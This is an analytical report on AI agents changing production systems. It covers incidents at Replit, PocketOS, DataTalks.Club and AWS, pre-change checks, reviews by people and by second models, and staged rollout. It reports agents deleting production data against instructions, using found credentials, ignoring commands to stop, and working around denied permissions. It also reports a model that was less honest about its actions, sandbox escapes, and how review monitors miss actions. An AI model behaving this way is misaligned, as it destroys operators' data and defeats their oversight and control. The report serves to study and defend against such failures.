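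Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. The instruction was clear and he had a chance to stop the agent, so the incident is best explained by a false belief that he and the agent shared. The agent came closest to overreach when it replaced the state file with an old one he had supplied for comparison. Earlier, it had sensibly recommended keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

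### What the cases have in common

| Incident | Instruction | Permissions | Apparent belief | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Not published; to resolve an issue, according to an employee | Broader than Amazon expected | Unknown | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to the newspaper's sources |
| Replit | Make no changes without approval | Could change production from development | Unclear; the agent mentioned empty queries | Deleted production data |
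| PocketOS | A routine task in staging | A token for domains that also allowed deletion | Only staging would be affected | Deleted the production volume |
| DataTalks.Club | Delete only the duplicates | Could run Terraform on all the systems | The state file listed only duplicates | Deleted the production systems |

In every case, the permissions allowed the action. None of the incidents clearly began with a bad instruction, although the one at AWS might have. At Replit and DataTalks.Club, the instructions ruled out the deletions, so neither incident was a configuration error that had become a specification error.

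The agents also seem prone to rebuilding from scratch. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's own agent, asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up empty ones. This is a single short complaint, but it resembles what the sources described at AWS. Rebuilding is often a sensible repair for a test system that holds nothing of value, but it is dangerous when an agent does it to a system whose data nobody can recreate.

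### How often agents overreach

These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents complete without trouble. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it released no figures. The reported cases are also skewed, since a deleted database attracts more attention when an AI agent deleted it than when an engineer did.

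Overreach is easier to measure in tests because the total number of runs is known, though the tasks are artificial. When Ji and colleagues gave agents routine jobs, agents that knew the exact target still went beyond the task in nearly a third of the runs in which they acted.

Recent results from two large developers point in opposite directions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely than an earlier Mythos model to break out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

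In September, however, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was more likely than its predecessor to continue with a task without asking for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe, and was less honest about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation (reprinted in IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

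Each company tested its own models, so the results don't show which company's agents overreach less. But the problem doesn't automatically disappear as models improve. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, yet worse at staying within the task. An agent that can work alone for longer also has more opportunities to overreach.

Serious cases may still be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, mostly from testing and training. It found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and no others as serious. Four in 481 million understates the risk from models that can reach outside systems, because most of the models in the search probably couldn't. An earlier search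 covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought such access was possible. It found three of the four incidents, a rate of about one in 47,000, and missed the fourth because its list of transcripts was incomplete.

In all four incidents, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. This human error made the task description false, and the models acted on that description. If agents take over more work, ordinary misconfigurations will matter more, because they can determine whether an action is a harmless exercise or an intrusion.

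### Permitted actions that combine badly

An agent can also cause harm when someone plants false or malicious text in the logs or tickets it reads. Several agents can cause trouble without such interference, even if each stays within its task.

Suppose an office has two links to the internet, and at least one must always stay up. One agent has the task of updating the first link, and another has the task of updating the second:

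| Time | First agent | Second agent | Links still up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Checks that link 2 is up | Checks that link 1 is up | Both |
| 10:01 | Takes link 1 down | Prepares its update | Link 2 |
| 10:02 | Updates link 1 | Takes link 2 down | None |

Both agents had permission, and both checks were accurate at 10:00. By 10:02 the second agent's information was out of date. Two technicians or two scripts could have the same accident. The delayed program in the DynamoDB outage at AWS relied on an old check in much the same way.

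Agents could make such collisions harder to predict. Suppose one agent has to reduce costs and removes spare servers, while another has to keep a website fast and adds them. Each might treat the other's changes as faults and keep reversing them. Two badly designed scripts could do the same, but an engineer could find the conflict by reading them in advance. Agents choose many of their steps while they work, so the conflict may not be visible until both are running. This argument is plausible, but it is based on reasoning and the record of older programs. No public incident report appears to describe an outage in which several language-model agents collided like this.

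Huang makes a related argument about a single agent's actions. People authorise a task and software checks individual operations, but the harm appears in the outcome. A user could therefore approve 47 separate steps without approving their combined result.

That describes DataTalks.Club well. Unpacking the old state file and running `destroy` were each reasonable steps, but together they deleted the platform. It fits PocketOS less well, because a single command did the damage there. Anyone who had seen that command and known which volume it named would have had good reason to stop it without examining the whole sequence.

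### Which failures are new

Human operators already show all of these failures in some form, while scripts show only some of them:

| Failure | Human operators | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Using permissions that are broader than intended | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on a false belief about the system | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted actions that combine badly | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing a drastic action that nobody requested | Yes | Only if a programmer wrote it in |
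| Ignoring or losing an instruction | Yes | Only through a bug |
| Inventing an explanation afterwards | Yes | No, although their logs may be incomplete |

Whether agents add new kinds of failure therefore depends on what they replace. A company that replaces a script with an agent becomes exposed to the last three kinds, but the agent can also handle situations the script's author did not foresee. When an agent replaces a technician, the same kinds of failure were already possible, so the important questions are how often they happen and how much damage they do.

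Abdelwahab sees a more basic difference between agents and people. He thinks a person who runs a command knows why, understands that production differs from staging, and stops to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going. Railway has an interest in this comparison, since its own system accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation. The comparison also overrates people, since one operator in the website study by Oppenheimer and colleagues unknowingly wiped the last good copy of a database, and Grigorev approved the command that deleted his platform.

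A technician who searched unrelated files for a password and used it to delete a database would expect to be fired. Most people stay well within their permissions because of such consequences and because they know what their colleagues would object to. An agent faces no such consequences, so its restraint has to come from its training, its instructions and the limits of its account.

Agents can also lose an instruction in a way that would be strange in a person. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked OpenClaw, an AI assistant, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The assistant's memory system dropped that condition, and it began deleting messages. It kept deleting them after she sent several commands to stop, until she shut it down by hand. People forget instructions too, but a competent human assistant would rarely forget the main condition of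 a job while still doing the rest efficiently. Of the failures in these cases, this one comes closest to being a new kind of failure.

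## Checks before a change is applied

Every check compares a proposed change with a reference, such as the grammar of the configuration language, a model of the network or the original ticket. It can find a fault only if the fault makes the change conflict with that reference. For example, if the payroll server has moved and both the firewall rule and the test use its old address, the test will miss the error. To judge a check, we therefore need to know where its reference comes from.

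### Format and type checks

The easiest checks to run compare a change with the rules of the configuration language. A format check rejects a misspelled command, and a type check rejects a word in a field that takes a number. A check like this could have stopped the policy with blank fields that crashed Google's Service Control in June 2025, if Google had marked those fields as required.

Yin and colleagues found that about half of the bad parameters in their sample were valid settings, which checks for validity would accept. *Analyzing BGP Route Policies*, a tutorial for the network configuration analysis tool Batfish, gives an example. A router should announce every route with the tag 20:30, which marks routes from customers, but someone has typed 2:30 in the router's list of tags. Both are valid tags, so the router accepts the list and then fails to announce some customers' routes.

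After its route leak of January 2026, Cloudflare planned to check the structure of its rules more strictly. Herdes and Strickx write that the automatic tests run before new code goes live will look for "empty or erroneous policy terms", where a term is a single rule made up of conditions and an action. This test is the obvious remedy, because the leak began when automation deleted the list of addresses from several such rules.

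The damaged rule that Cloudflare published still required routes to be internal, so a test that looked only for rules without conditions would have approved it. To catch another leak like January's, the test has to reject any rule that has lost its address list, even if other conditions remain. Cloudflare also plans to make its policies explicitly reject any route from a provider or a peer, which would help even if a later rule broke in a way nobody had predicted.

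### How a configuration analyser works

Batfish computes what a set of configuration files would make a network do, before anyone loads them. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe four stages:

1. Batfish translates the files from all the routers, which may come from different manufacturers, into one common format.
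2. It takes a description of the surroundings, such as which links are up and what neighbouring networks announce, and simulates the exchange of routes until it knows where each router would send traffic.
3. It tests whether the result has a property that the engineer specifies, such as "no packet from A reaches B".
4. If the property fails, it gives an example of a packet that violates it and identifies the settings responsible.

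An ordinary connection test tries one packet, whereas Batfish considers every possible packet. The analysis takes minutes, even for networks with thousands of devices.

Batfish can find some faults without a statement of what the operator wants. Batfish's *Analyzing ACLs and Firewall Rules* describes a check that every line of an access list matches at least some packets. In the guest network example, an agent might put the line that blocks guests below a line that admits all traffic. The new line would then never match anything, and Batfish could report it.

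### Finding a rule that has lost its condition

Suppose that a company owns the addresses in 203.0.113.0/24 and tags its customers' routes with 20:30. Its policy for announcing routes to its internet provider ends with this rule:

```
route-map to_provider permit 300
 match ip address prefix-list old-site
```

The rule announces the addresses of an old office, which lie inside the company's own block. The office closes, and a script deletes the second line because it refers to the old site. That leaves:

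```
route-map to_provider permit 300
```

On this make of router, a rule with no conditions accepts every route. The company could therefore announce other networks' routes to its provider, as Allegheny Technologies did.

To find the fault, an engineer can adapt a question from the Batfish tutorial and ask whether the policy would permit any route outside the company's addresses that has no customer tag.

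```
others = BgpRouteConstraints(
    prefix="203.0.113.0/24:24-32",
    complementPrefix=True,
    communities="!20:30")
bf.q.searchRoutePolicies(
    policies="to_provider",
    inputConstraints=others,
    action="permit")
```

The first command describes the routes that should stay inside. The numbers 24-32 include every smaller block within the company's own block, `complementPrefix` selects everything outside that range, and the exclamation mark means "without this tag". The second command searches for a route that fits this description and that the policy would accept.

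| Policy | Answer |
|---|---|
| With the condition | No results |
| Without the condition | A route such as 10.0.0.0/8, permitted by rule 300 |

An empty answer proves that no such route can get out, as long as Batfish models the router correctly. A non-empty answer gives the engineer a specific route to look at and the rule to repair. The question does not mention the old office, so the company can write it once and run it before every change, whether the change comes from a person, a script or an agent.

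Cloudflare's real rule would have been a harder test, because an analyser would have found the leak only if it modelled how broadly Juniper routers interpret "internal". Brown and colleagues found that most inaccuracies in Batfish's model came from behaviour that manufacturers had never documented, such as what a router does when its settings refer to a routing policy that doesn't exist. They rarely traced inaccuracies to bugs or differences between versions of the router software, which people commonly blame. They now test undocumented behaviour on emulated routers.

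An analyser also checks only what someone asks it to check. For example, it could have computed how many routes would reach Rogers's core after staff deleted a filter, but someone would have had to ask for that number and know how many routes the core routers could hold.

### Invariants and the problem of stating them

The Batfish question above tests an invariant. Such tests can catch a specification error if someone else remembered what the ticket left out. Suppose the network team wrote an invariant two years ago that auditors must always be able to open the payroll page. If a new ticket asks an agent to block guests and forgets to mention the auditors, the agent may follow the ticket exactly as written, but the change will fail the older test and someone will have to decide which instruction applies.

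Invariants are surprisingly hard to write precisely. Brown and colleagues give the example "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts", where a host is any machine on the network. This could mean that every machine in A should reach every machine in B, that every machine in A should reach at least one in B, that at least one in A should reach every one in B, or that at least one in A should reach at least one in B. An engineer who picks the wrong meaning puts a specification error into the check.

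An invariant can also fail when the configuration is correct. A company may want computer A to reach service B, but the network should still drop packets from A that carry a forged sender address. Batfish considers all packets, so it may report the forged ones as a violation, and a long list of such reports can hide a real fault. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced Batfish, tested three properties on two university networks and found many violations of each. Operators confirmed that most were configuration errors.

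### Testing the combined effect

Microsoft's invariant in the Azure outage of July 2026 was sound, but Microsoft checked it by testing the devices one by one. A correct test would have removed all the devices at once in a model of the network.

Even that isn't enough if several people or agents are working at the same time. Let *D* be the devices that one change will remove, and *W* the devices that other changes have already removed or have permission to remove. Up(*X*) again means that at least one path remains without the devices in *X*. The check should test

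Up(*D* ∪ *W*)

and add *D* to *W* as soon as it approves the change. Otherwise two agents could each get approval to take down one of an office's two links.

Microsoft's two accounts of the outage differ on when the check ran. *Microsoft’s Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) summarises the preliminary review, in which Microsoft confirmed that one path would remain and automation then added unchecked devices to the list. In the final review, which Surfing Complexity quotes, the check ran on the expanded list but assessed each device separately. If the first account is right, Microsoft needed to repeat the check on the final instruction, whereas if the second is right, it needed to test the devices together.

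### Comparing the change with the original request

Neither remedy would detect that the repair had grown from one device to a whole datacenter's worth. If the faulty software had added only devices on the path already due for repair, the other path would have stayed up and even a perfect test of the invariant would have passed. Microsoft would still have taken equipment out of service that nobody had asked it to touch.

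In the final account, the check took its list of devices from software that had already made the mistake. It could test whether the removal was safe, but it could not detect that nobody had requested most of it. A check that starts from the machine's translation of a request inherits its errors, so at least one check has to start from the original request.

At Azure, a very simple program could have compared the device in the repair request with the devices in the instruction. In February 2026, Cloudflare could have compared the blocks its clean-up task was about to delete with the list of customers who had asked to remove one. Legitimate changes sometimes involve more than the request mentions. For example, repairing one device may mean moving traffic off another, so the comparison should flag additions and require an explanation.

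When a request is written in ordinary language, a person or a language model has to compare it with the proposed change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A second model, which reviews Claude's actions before they run, detected the mismatch and blocked the assignment.

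A faithful translation of a request will still fail if the request is based on a false belief about the system. In another outage, Microsoft removed a DNS record that some customers needed to log in, because a configuration file wrongly indicated that the record was not in use. A separate program should have detected the mismatch between the file and the live system, but it had a defect. Reviewers correctly rated the change as high risk, but their review also failed as a check because it did not accurately capture the possible impact. Comparing the removal with the request would not have revealed the error, since both relied on the same incorrect file; only a check of the live system could have done so.

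### Previews of what will change

A preview shows how the system would differ after a change. Its value depends on whether it shows the text of the settings or their effects. Cloudflare's preview in January listed nine deleted lines, all naming Bogotá. A preview of the effects would have listed thousands of other networks' addresses that Cloudflare's Miami site was about to announce, and hardly anyone would have approved the change.

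*Make Route Leaks History* (Parikh, 2020) outlines a way to preview how a policy change would affect routes that arrive from a neighbour. An engineer collects the routes that the neighbour currently sends and uses Batfish to compare which of them the old and new policies would accept. The engineer doesn't have to write an invariant first. Unless the engineer adds other conditions to the test, the method misses rules that go wrong only under those conditions, such as the 2002 routing policy that leaked routes after a link failed.

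Most agents show people much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products contain a single line with the raw command, while lists of edits and written plans give the reviewer the most information. A command may reveal almost nothing about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 290 reports of agents damaging files, weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of the reports, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain enough. (Some reports involved both.)

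Previews are the best chance to catch a specification error if the person who wrote the request reads them. For example, an operator who forgot about visiting auditors when writing a request would probably remember them on reading "visiting auditors will lose access to the payroll page", but a colleague who had never heard of the auditors might not object.

### Permissions and protection against deletion

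Permission checks compare an action with what the account is allowed to do, regardless of the reason for the action. They are most useful against overreach. At PocketOS, a token that could only change web domains would have prevented the agent from deleting the production database. A temporary token would also have helped if it had expired before the agent found it in an unrelated file.

Deletion protection makes the system refuse to delete a database until someone switches the protection off, so one mistaken command isn't enough to delete it. But an agent that has decided to delete the database may switch the protection off first, so the agent's account should not have permission to do that.

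Narrow permissions cannot block a bad change while allowing a good one of the same type. Cloudflare's clean-up task needed permission to delete customers' blocks because that was its job. People also tend to widen permissions as they tire of requests. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without asking. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect.

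An agent that is denied permission may also look for another way to do the same thing. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. This persistence is useful if the person objected only to the method, but it is overreach if they objected to the goal.

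### How well people review agents' requests

After the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon introduced several safeguards at AWS, including "mandatory peer review for production access". A colleague who read "delete and recreate the environment" might well have objected. Amazon did not specify whether the reviewer approves each change or only access. If the reviewer approves only access, an agent could still choose a drastic repair after the review.

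People approve nearly all of the permission requests that agents make. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

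Anthropic tested the reviewers directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and told them that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could never run, so approving it did no harm. They then compared the testers' decisions with those of the second model that reviews actions in Claude Code's "auto mode":

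| | Model blocked the command | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding human review to the model would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands in total. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, a lower rate than their 13.6% overall, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise.

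Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. An engineer responsible for a live network would have much more reason to be careful. The study also tested a long series of small requests, while peer review normally involves one considered change. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so people seem to engage more with plans than with commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show how many faults they find.

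Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Another model judged the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the gap may reflect different users or tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

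*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) helps explain when that review is worthwhile.

*Approve What, Exactly?* concludes that approval protects only against the effects that the prompt describes. An engineer who approves "delete volume" has not necessarily approved the loss of the production database. In the paper's simulations, each prompt makes people more likely to approve the next one, and prompting less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the actions that matter.

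### Whether a second model is an independent reviewer

Auto mode's result is encouraging for clearly dangerous commands, but a second model can still miss an error that comes from an ambiguous instruction. A model given the instruction "block guest access to the payroll server" might write a rule that also blocks the auditors, who use the guest network. The rule does what the instruction literally asks, so a second model checking it against the same instruction could approve it for the same reason the first model wrote it.

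The chance that a bad change gets through is

*P*(writer is wrong) × *P*(reviewer approves, given that the writer is wrong)

If the writer misreads 10% of ambiguous tickets and the reviewer independently misses 11% of those errors, about 1% of those tickets lead to a bad change. If the reviewer misreads the same tickets in the same way, the rate stays close to 10%.

No study here measures that overlap for network changes, but two sources suggest the problem exists. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the AmPermBench benchmark, in which automated reviewers missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewing model may allow risky actions if the user's intention is unclear or it has too little information about the system.

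Giving a reviewer different information may matter more than using a different model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the reviewing model, mainly by giving it more facts about the system it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. For the payroll rule, a human colleague who read only the ticket would be no more independent than the second model. A useful reviewer would read the existing access list and ask the operator about the auditors.

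### Which checks catch which failures

| Check | Configuration error | Specification error | False belief about the system | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type | Only invalid settings | No | No | No |
| Analyser with invariants | Yes, if an invariant covers it | Only if it breaks an invariant | Mainly about how settings behave | Only if the result breaks an invariant |
| Comparison with the request | Yes | No | No, if the request contains the same belief | Yes |
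| Preview of effects | Yes, if the reader notices | Yes, if the requester reads it | Yes, if it uses live data | Yes, if the reader notices |
| Permissions and deletion protection | Can limit the harm | Can limit the harm | Can limit the harm | Yes, unless the account can do too much |
| Second person | Sometimes | If the reviewer knows what the requester wants | If the reviewer knows the system | If the prompt shows the action clearly |
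| Second model | Often | Seldom, unless it asks | If it reads the live system | Often, if the limits are clear |

The entries for analysers, permissions and previews follow from how those checks work. The entries for the second person and the second model are more tentative, because the measurements behind them come mostly from coding rather than network operations.

### Authority and evidence of safety

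Bilal and colleagues argue that an agent's authority should grow only as fast as the checks around it. They describe each level of authority *k* as

*A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ^read, *T*ₖ^write, *G*ₖ)

where the two *T* terms are the tools that the agent may use to read and to change the system, and *G*ₖ is the set of checks that it cannot bypass. On this view, an agent that gains a tool for changing routers also needs stronger checks, such as an analyser and a way to undo the change.

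There is less published evidence for systems with more authority to make changes. Of the 185 sources in the survey, 28 directly evaluate language models on operations work, and only 13 of those describe complete operational systems. Eight of the 13 systems only read and diagnose, and six of those eight have evidence from production. The other five can propose or make limited changes. Only one has evidence from an operational case, and researchers tested the other four in controlled settings.

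None of the 13 evaluations covers the whole sequence in which an agent proposes a change, an independent check verifies it, the system applies it, and a rollback reverses it if necessary. Each check may work well alone, but these studies don't show how reliably the checks work together. Some companies run agents without publishing details, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge, so better evidence may exist in private.

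## Limits on damage after a change goes live

Some faulty changes pass every check. The harm then depends on how many people they affect and how soon someone reverses them. Operators can limit a change's reach and reverse it quickly without knowing what it was meant to achieve, so the same measures can reduce the harm from a mistyped address, an incomplete ticket or an agent that has gone beyond its task.

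### A formula for expected damage

A rough estimate of the damage from a team's changes in a year is the product of four numbers:

*D* = *N* × *p* × *s* × *t*

*N* is the number of changes, *p* is the chance that a change is faulty, *s* is the share of users that a faulty change reaches, and *t* is how long it affects them. If *t* is in minutes, *D* is the average user's downtime in minutes.

Suppose that people make 1,000 changes a year, that 1% are faulty, and that each fault cuts off every user for 60 minutes. Agents then take over the work. Only 0.3% of their changes are faulty, but changes have become so cheap that the team now makes 5,000:

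| | Changes | Faulty | Number of faults | Users reached | Downtime for the average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 100% | 600 minutes |
| Agents | 5,000 | 0.3% | 15 | 100% | 900 minutes |
| Agents with limited spread | 5,000 | 0.3% | 15 | 5% | 45 minutes |

The agents' fault rate is less than a third of the people's, yet users lose 50% more time to the agents' faults. The agents would need a fault rate of 0.2% for the losses to be equal. Confining each fault to 5% of users cuts the agents' total from 900 minutes to 45. To achieve that through accuracy alone, the agents could make only one faulty change in about 6,700.

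The formula assumes that faults are separate events and that their spread is fixed, but a limit can fail. If one of the 15 faults escapes the 5% limit and reaches everyone, the total rises from 45 minutes to 102, and that fault accounts for more than half of it. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage was such a case, because engineers were introducing one change gradually when they sent a related one everywhere at once.

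The four numbers also affect one another. A fault that reaches everyone may disable the tools for repairing it, as happened at Facebook and Rogers, so a larger *s* can mean a longer *t*. A team that makes five times as many changes may test each one less, which raises *p*. Minutes of downtime are a poor measure of some harms, such as a failed emergency call or a deleted database. The formula also omits the risk of leaving a system unchanged, which can be high if the system has a security flaw.

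### The outages of November 2026

Security patches have recently become much more common. AI models now find flaws faster than people did, and companies hurry to fix them before attackers with similar models can exploit them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures that Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

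A company installs such an update as a package, so the number of changes need not have risen eightfold. But a larger package has more fixes that can go wrong. If each fix independently had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something at a particular company, an update with 170 fixes would have about a 1.7% chance of breaking something there, and one with 1,400 fixes about a 13% chance.

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of outages in the United States led many people to ask whether this pace had become dangerous. Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed on the Thursday. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide on the Friday and that airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. On the Monday, JPMorgan Chase's customers had trouble reaching their accounts. On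 the Tuesday, several Apple services and the National Security Agency (NSA)'s classified network went down.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Fortune that botched patches for flaws found by AI had played a part in the NSA outage and the "banking outages", as Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'*. Three anonymous sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress the same explanation. But in his own statement, Warner called his assessment preliminary and did not name any of the affected systems, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

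The organisations' public accounts are less specific, or point elsewhere:

| Outage | The organisation's explanation | Link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under load | General remarks by officials about the outages as a group |
| FAA, 13 November | A flood of data on its network, possibly from a site with a new router | The same general remarks |
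| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in a hardware system on its premises | Warner's office and anonymous sources |
| NSA, 17 November | Trouble during scheduled routine maintenance | Warner's office and anonymous sources |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | The same general remarks |

The NSA and JPMorgan explanations are compatible with the senator's, because staff often install patches during scheduled maintenance and a patch can introduce a bug. But neither organisation has publicly confirmed that this happened. It is also unclear which banks the spokesperson meant. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks with outages that week. But *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that, on the Monday, JPMorgan called the problem a Chase-only issue and Bank of America's own services were working.

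The evidence so far points to an equipment change at the FAA. Its contractor L3Harris had been installing a router at a radio site in Arkansas, one of two possible sources of the data. The network stabilised once the FAA isolated both sites, and the agency stopped installing that type of router while it investigated.

*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio describing the events as having distinct causes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the disruptions to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. Both could be right, since many companies rushing to patch at once can make unrelated failures more likely.

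Some engineers doubt that the outages need a common explanation. Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb says in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) that the incidents had very little in common. The outage tracker Downdetector received nearly 6 million American problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, when five is typical. One bad week is weak evidence that outages are becoming more common, particularly when some of the country's most widely used services failed that week.

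Microsoft has published the most detailed explanation, and patching is not at the centre of it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a latent Windows defect, meaning one that was already present but had caused no trouble. It affected a configuration that Exchange Online used on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to the email service, and was absent from standard Windows. Three conditions then coincided:

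- planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers
- traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateways
- North American traffic was at its daily peak

Microsoft considers this combination normal, and the servers would have handled it if not for the defect. Instead they stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed traffic. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a containment system failed.

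Redistributing load from failed servers can turn a small failure into a large one. Suppose ten servers are each running at 80% of capacity. If two fail, the other eight must run at 100%. If a third fails, the remaining seven would need to run at 114%, so they fail too. Fong-Jones compares such cascades to a broken traffic light that sends cars into the surrounding streets until the whole district is jammed.

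The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes by Microsoft's count, but Redmond (2026), who writes about Microsoft 365, reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email began to return after nearly 18 hours. Even *t* in the formula is therefore an average over people who lost service for quite different lengths of time.

None of the organisations has attributed its outage to a change applied by an AI agent. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing, but the published explanations don't support this. The outages are indirectly relevant to agents. If finding a flaw takes seconds and testing a fix takes days, finding flaws faster leaves more fixes waiting to be tested, and people under pressure shorten the tests. Agents that write configuration changes faster than anyone can check them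 could create the same pressure.

### Staged rollout

Staged rollout reduces *s* by applying a change to a small part of the system and widening it only while health measures stay good. Suppose that a company loads a new setting on 1% of its machines, extends it to 10% after 15 minutes, to 50% after 30 and to all of them after 45, and stops as soon as errors rise. The result depends on how soon the fault shows:

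| Time until errors rise | Machines with the new setting |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1% |
| 20 minutes | 10% |
| 40 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 100% |

Nobody has to know whether errors have risen because the setting contains a typo or because it is exactly what an ill-considered ticket requested.

Software companies have long released new programs this way, but often sent configuration everywhere at once. After its two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to end this practice. It declared the programme complete on 1 May 2026 (*Code Orange*, 2026).

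Snapstone, the central tool, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors health metrics and automatically reverses the change if they worsen. Teams can package a data file like the one that started the November 2025 outage, or an off switch like the one involved in the December outage. Cloudflare writes that, in most cases, its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly. That wording leaves room for exceptions, which the earlier outages suggest will matter most.

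Cloudflare has also begun to divide its services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, go first to the copy for free customers. A bad change should now affect only a small percentage of them before the system reverses it. This reduces the total harm partly by exposing free customers to bad changes before paying customers.

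Staged rollouts take time, so busy teams run several at once. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers in one week, often with several spreading in parallel. When errors rise during overlapping rollouts, operators have a harder time telling which change caused them. If agents multiply the number of changes, operators may have to reverse several good ones to be sure of removing the bad one.

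When a company rolls out an urgent security patch in stages, the machines still waiting for it remain open to attack. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, since attackers can exploit known flaws. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. This risk of attack is a good reason not to spend a month on a rollout, but a much weaker reason to skip an hour of staging after a company has already spent days preparing the patch.

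### When staged updates resume together

The Azure outage of 30 September 2026 shows how a gradual process can become a sudden one. Microsoft normally spreads gateway updates over time, but after a pause they resumed together. Many gateways restarted within a short period and requested their configurations from the shared control service in their region. These requests overwhelmed the service, which an earlier change had slowed.

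Customers in at least 33 regions had trouble managing their networks between 20:30 UTC and 02:15 the next morning, although the worst period varied by region.

Some customers also lost connections through ExpressRoute, which links their premises to Azure. Its gateways have redundant instances, so one can carry traffic while another restarts. After the first instance restarted, the update system marked it healthy before it had recovered its routes. The system then restarted the other instance, and for a while neither could carry traffic.

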